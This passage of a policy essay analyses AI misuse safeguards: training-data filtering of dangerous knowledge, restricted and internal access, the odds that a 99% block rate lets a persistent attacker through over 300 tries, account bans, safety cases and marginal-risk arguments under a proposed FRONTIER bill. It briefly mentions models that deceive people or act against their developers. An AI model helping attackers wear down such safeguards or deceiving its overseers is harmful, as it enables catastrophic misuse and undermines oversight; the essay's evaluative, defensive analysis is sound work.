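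The filtered models knew much less about topics used as proxies for biological weapons knowledge, and O'Brien and colleagues found no loss in unrelated subjects. The models also resisted relearning this material through up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of related text, over ten times as much as models protected by the best safeguards added after initial training. O'Brien and colleagues admit that this isn't much computation for a capable attacker. They think good data might be harder to get than computation, since even the harmless substitute material they used cost over $200,000 to produce.

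Filtering had reduced the models' knowledge, but they could still understand and apply dangerous information if someone supplied it, for example through a search tool.

Filtering training data also seems to work better on capabilities than on propensities. Other researchers have found that removing toxic text doesn't reliably stop a model from producing it. O'Brien and colleagues suggest this is because a model needs no particular knowledge to be rude, while technical knowledge depends on precise facts from a small share of the documents.

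In later work, Rathi and Radford removed medical knowledge, as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, by filtering individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Filtering whole documents was much less effective, with results matching an unfiltered model trained with about one-thirtieth of the computing power. Both methods worked better as the models got larger, which is encouraging, although the leading models are far larger than any in this experiment.

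Other results are less encouraging. OpenAI roughly halved several sets of biology data used to train gpt-oss, but Wallace and colleagues found that the model did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a similar OpenAI model trained without that reduction. This isn't very surprising, because a model can still learn a fact from the half that remains.

Careful filtering also has drawbacks. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a filter that caught 98% of the targeted material but removed over 8% of the training data, and more than half of what it flagged was harmless. Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering's success may depend heavily on how developers do it, and that it seems to work better for whole scientific fields than for niche topics. It is unclear whether filtering can work for hacking, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. The developer of the invented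 model therefore probably couldn't rely on filtering.

Filtering training data can thus change the capability itself, at least when the capability depends on specialised knowledge. A coverage test needs no exception for filtered models, because a model that lacks the knowledge will do badly even with its refusals and output filters off. Testers should, however, give the model the documents and search tools that an attacker would have, because a model that fails from memory but succeeds with a textbook still has the capability. Credit should depend on the test result rather than on whether the developer filtered the data.

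### Limited access and internal use

Restricting who can use a model reduces the expected number of attackers but leaves the model's capability unchanged. Suppose that 1 in 100,000 people would use a model for a serious attack. A product with 10 million users would have about 100 attackers. In a programme with 200 testers, the expected number would be 0.002, even if the developer vetted nobody. The restriction should count heavily in an adequacy test. It should not count in a coverage test, because the developer could open the programme to everyone the next day, and someone who stole the weights wouldn't need an account.

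O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a developer could filter dangerous knowledge out of a model, then give trusted users access to a separate database that contains it. The model would then have the dangerous capability only for those users. Testers should probably classify the model and database together, because the developer offers them together. But a thief who took only the weights would get just the filtered model, so the developer would need to guard the database especially closely.

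The FRONTIER bill could handle such arrangements quite well, because an emergency order could apply to particular people, uses or ways of accessing a model, or depend on whether specified safeguards are in place. Safeguards would then affect how far the restriction goes. The Secretary of Commerce could, for example, cut off public access to a model while letting vetted security researchers keep using it, or forbid the developer from running the model without its filters.

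Internal use poses a different problem because the safeguards on a public product may not be running inside the company. Ziosi and colleagues note that companies often use their most advanced systems internally first, and that outsiders know little about how they decide to do so. Some researchers suspect that companies largely lack formal procedures for these decisions. The FRONTIER bill would require independent assessments of the largest developers to cover internal use as well as public release.

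An adequacy test should count only the safeguards that protect the version in question. The invented model's developer couldn't cite the 99% block rate for a version that its engineers use without refusals or filters. If the main worry is that the model will act against its developer's wishes, containment and monitoring are more relevant than a filter on users' requests. Bowen and colleagues accept that their proposal to compare results with and without safeguards is mainly about misuse, and that capability tests may reveal little about a model that deceives people.

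### What a 99% block rate means over many tries

Suppose one attacker sends the public version of the invented model 300 harmful requests, each with an independent 1% chance of getting through. The chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 95%. Each request still has a 0.3% chance of leading to a completed task, so the chance of at least one completed task is 1 − 0.997<sup>300</sup>, or about 59%.

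The safeguards still raise the average number of tries an attacker needs from about 3 to about 333. But they don't stop someone who can keep trying, and if ten people each made 300 tries, at least one would almost certainly succeed.

The result changes if the tries are not independent or if the developer bans the attacker:

| How the safeguards work | Chance of at least one completed task in up to 300 tries |
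| --- | --- |
| Each request has an independent 1% chance of getting through | 59% |
| The same, but the developer bans the attacker after 10 blocked requests | 3% |
| The safeguards miss 1% of requests but always treat the same request the same way, and the attacker repeats one request | 1% |
| After one request gets through, all the attacker's later requests do too | 95% |

If a tester sent one request from each of many accounts, the block rate would be about 99% in all four cases. The block rate alone is therefore a poor measure of how well the safeguards would hold up against a persistent attacker. A developer should also report how soon it bans people and how quickly it closes a gap once someone finds it. Bans are this effective only if the developer can keep banned people from returning, so identity checks may matter as much as a better filter.

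If the developer relied on the block rate alone, it would need a much higher one. To keep the chance of a completed task below 1% over 300 independent tries, the safeguards could let through only about 1 harmful request in 9,000. To show this with 95% confidence, the developer would have to test about 27,000 harmful requests that resemble what real attackers send, and the safeguards would have to block every one.

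### Weighing the remaining risk against the benefits

These calculations can't determine how much risk is acceptable. The FRONTIER bill proposes a standard for very large developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. They would have to hire a licensed outside organisation to assess, at least every six months, whether they achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both.

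This puts safeguards at the right stage. Whether the bill covers a developer depends on computing power, revenue and spending, so good filters can't exempt a developer, but they can help it pass the assessment. Considering benefits is also reasonable, since a standard based only on risk might keep a model off the market because of a tiny chance of misuse, even if the model helps find new medicines.

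However, the standard could be very lenient. Suppose a model brings $20 billion of benefits a year and has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of contributing to a disaster that costs $1 trillion. The expected loss is $100 million a year, so the model passes. A $5 million filter that removed 90% of the risk would prevent $90 million of expected losses a year, but the definition wouldn't require it, because the benefits outweigh the risk without it. The model would pass even if the yearly chance of disaster were just under 2%.

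Ziosi and colleagues describe an older approach to safety called ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"). It treats some risks as intolerable, requires companies to reduce others where reasonably practicable, and accepts the smallest without further action. ALARP would almost certainly require the developer to buy the filter, and a regulator might well consider a 2% yearly chance of a trillion-dollar disaster intolerable. Adding a similar requirement would greatly improve the bill's standard.

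The comparison also depends on forecast benefits, which the developer has a commercial reason to exaggerate. Customers and shareholders may get most of those benefits, while much of the risk falls on people who never use the model. The outside assessor has some incentive to be careful, because it can lose its licence if a model it approved turns out not to meet the required standard. But the developer hires the assessor, and victims of a catastrophe could sue the assessor only for wilful misconduct.

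### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal introduction of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Other industries have since adopted them, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind refer to them in their frameworks.

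The format suits an adequacy test because the developer has to explain which safeguards it relies on and why. The developer of the invented model couldn't argue that the model is unable to attack the water utility, since the model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. The developer would have to argue that the safeguards will hold, with evidence about the block rate, the bans and the security of the weights. If the argument assumed that tries are independent, a reviewer could see and challenge that assumption. If the developer ran the model internally without filters, it would need a separate argument for that use.

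Feakins and colleagues think that researchers working on AI safety cases use the term without following enough of the method. In their view, these researchers concentrate on the release decision and treat a system as safe because tests found nothing wrong. Aircraft makers also test their engines, but they justify their confidence mainly by the engineering decisions they made throughout development. A proper safety case starts during development and continues until the system is retired. Otherwise it can become "paper safety", a document used only to approve what the company had already decided to do.

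Feakins and colleagues also criticise Bowen and colleagues for suggesting that, under a safety-case approach, testing can stop after one compelling argument. Their criticism is right about how the method should work, but a company could still use it as Bowen and colleagues fear, by reporting a high block rate without ever measuring the underlying capability. A law could prevent this by requiring every safety case to include results with and without safeguards.

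A safety case doesn't determine how much risk is acceptable. Two developers could write equally thorough cases, one showing that an attacker with 300 tries has a 1% chance of success and the other showing a 59% chance. A regulator would still need a limit on that chance to decide whether either risk is acceptable.

### Marginal risk as a defence

Developers can also defend a release by arguing that it adds little to the risk from existing models. For gpt-oss, this argument partly took the place of safeguards. Wallace and colleagues report that OpenAI gave the comparison with existing models more weight than in earlier releases because the company could do so little once the weights were public.

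The result depends on the baseline. OpenAI compared its specially trained versions of gpt-oss with DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen models that it had not trained in the same way, which probably made gpt-oss seem to add more risk than it did. But the next developer can include gpt-oss in its own baseline, which brings back the "boiling frog" problem. If each of ten releases raises an attacker's chance of success by 5% over the release before it, the chance rises by 63% in total. Wallace and colleagues warn about this pattern and recommend considering absolute risk as well.

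Marginal risk is most useful for deciding whether withholding a model would prevent harm. If people can already download an equally capable model, withholding another one prevents little harm. That doesn't show that either model is safe, and it can't justify releasing the first such model. A regulator could therefore set an absolute limit on risk and allow comparisons with other models only below that limit.

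The FRONTIER bill specifies a baseline for its public information exclusion but not for its standard for acceptable mitigation, so a developer might try to count only the risk that its model adds to the risk from rivals' models.
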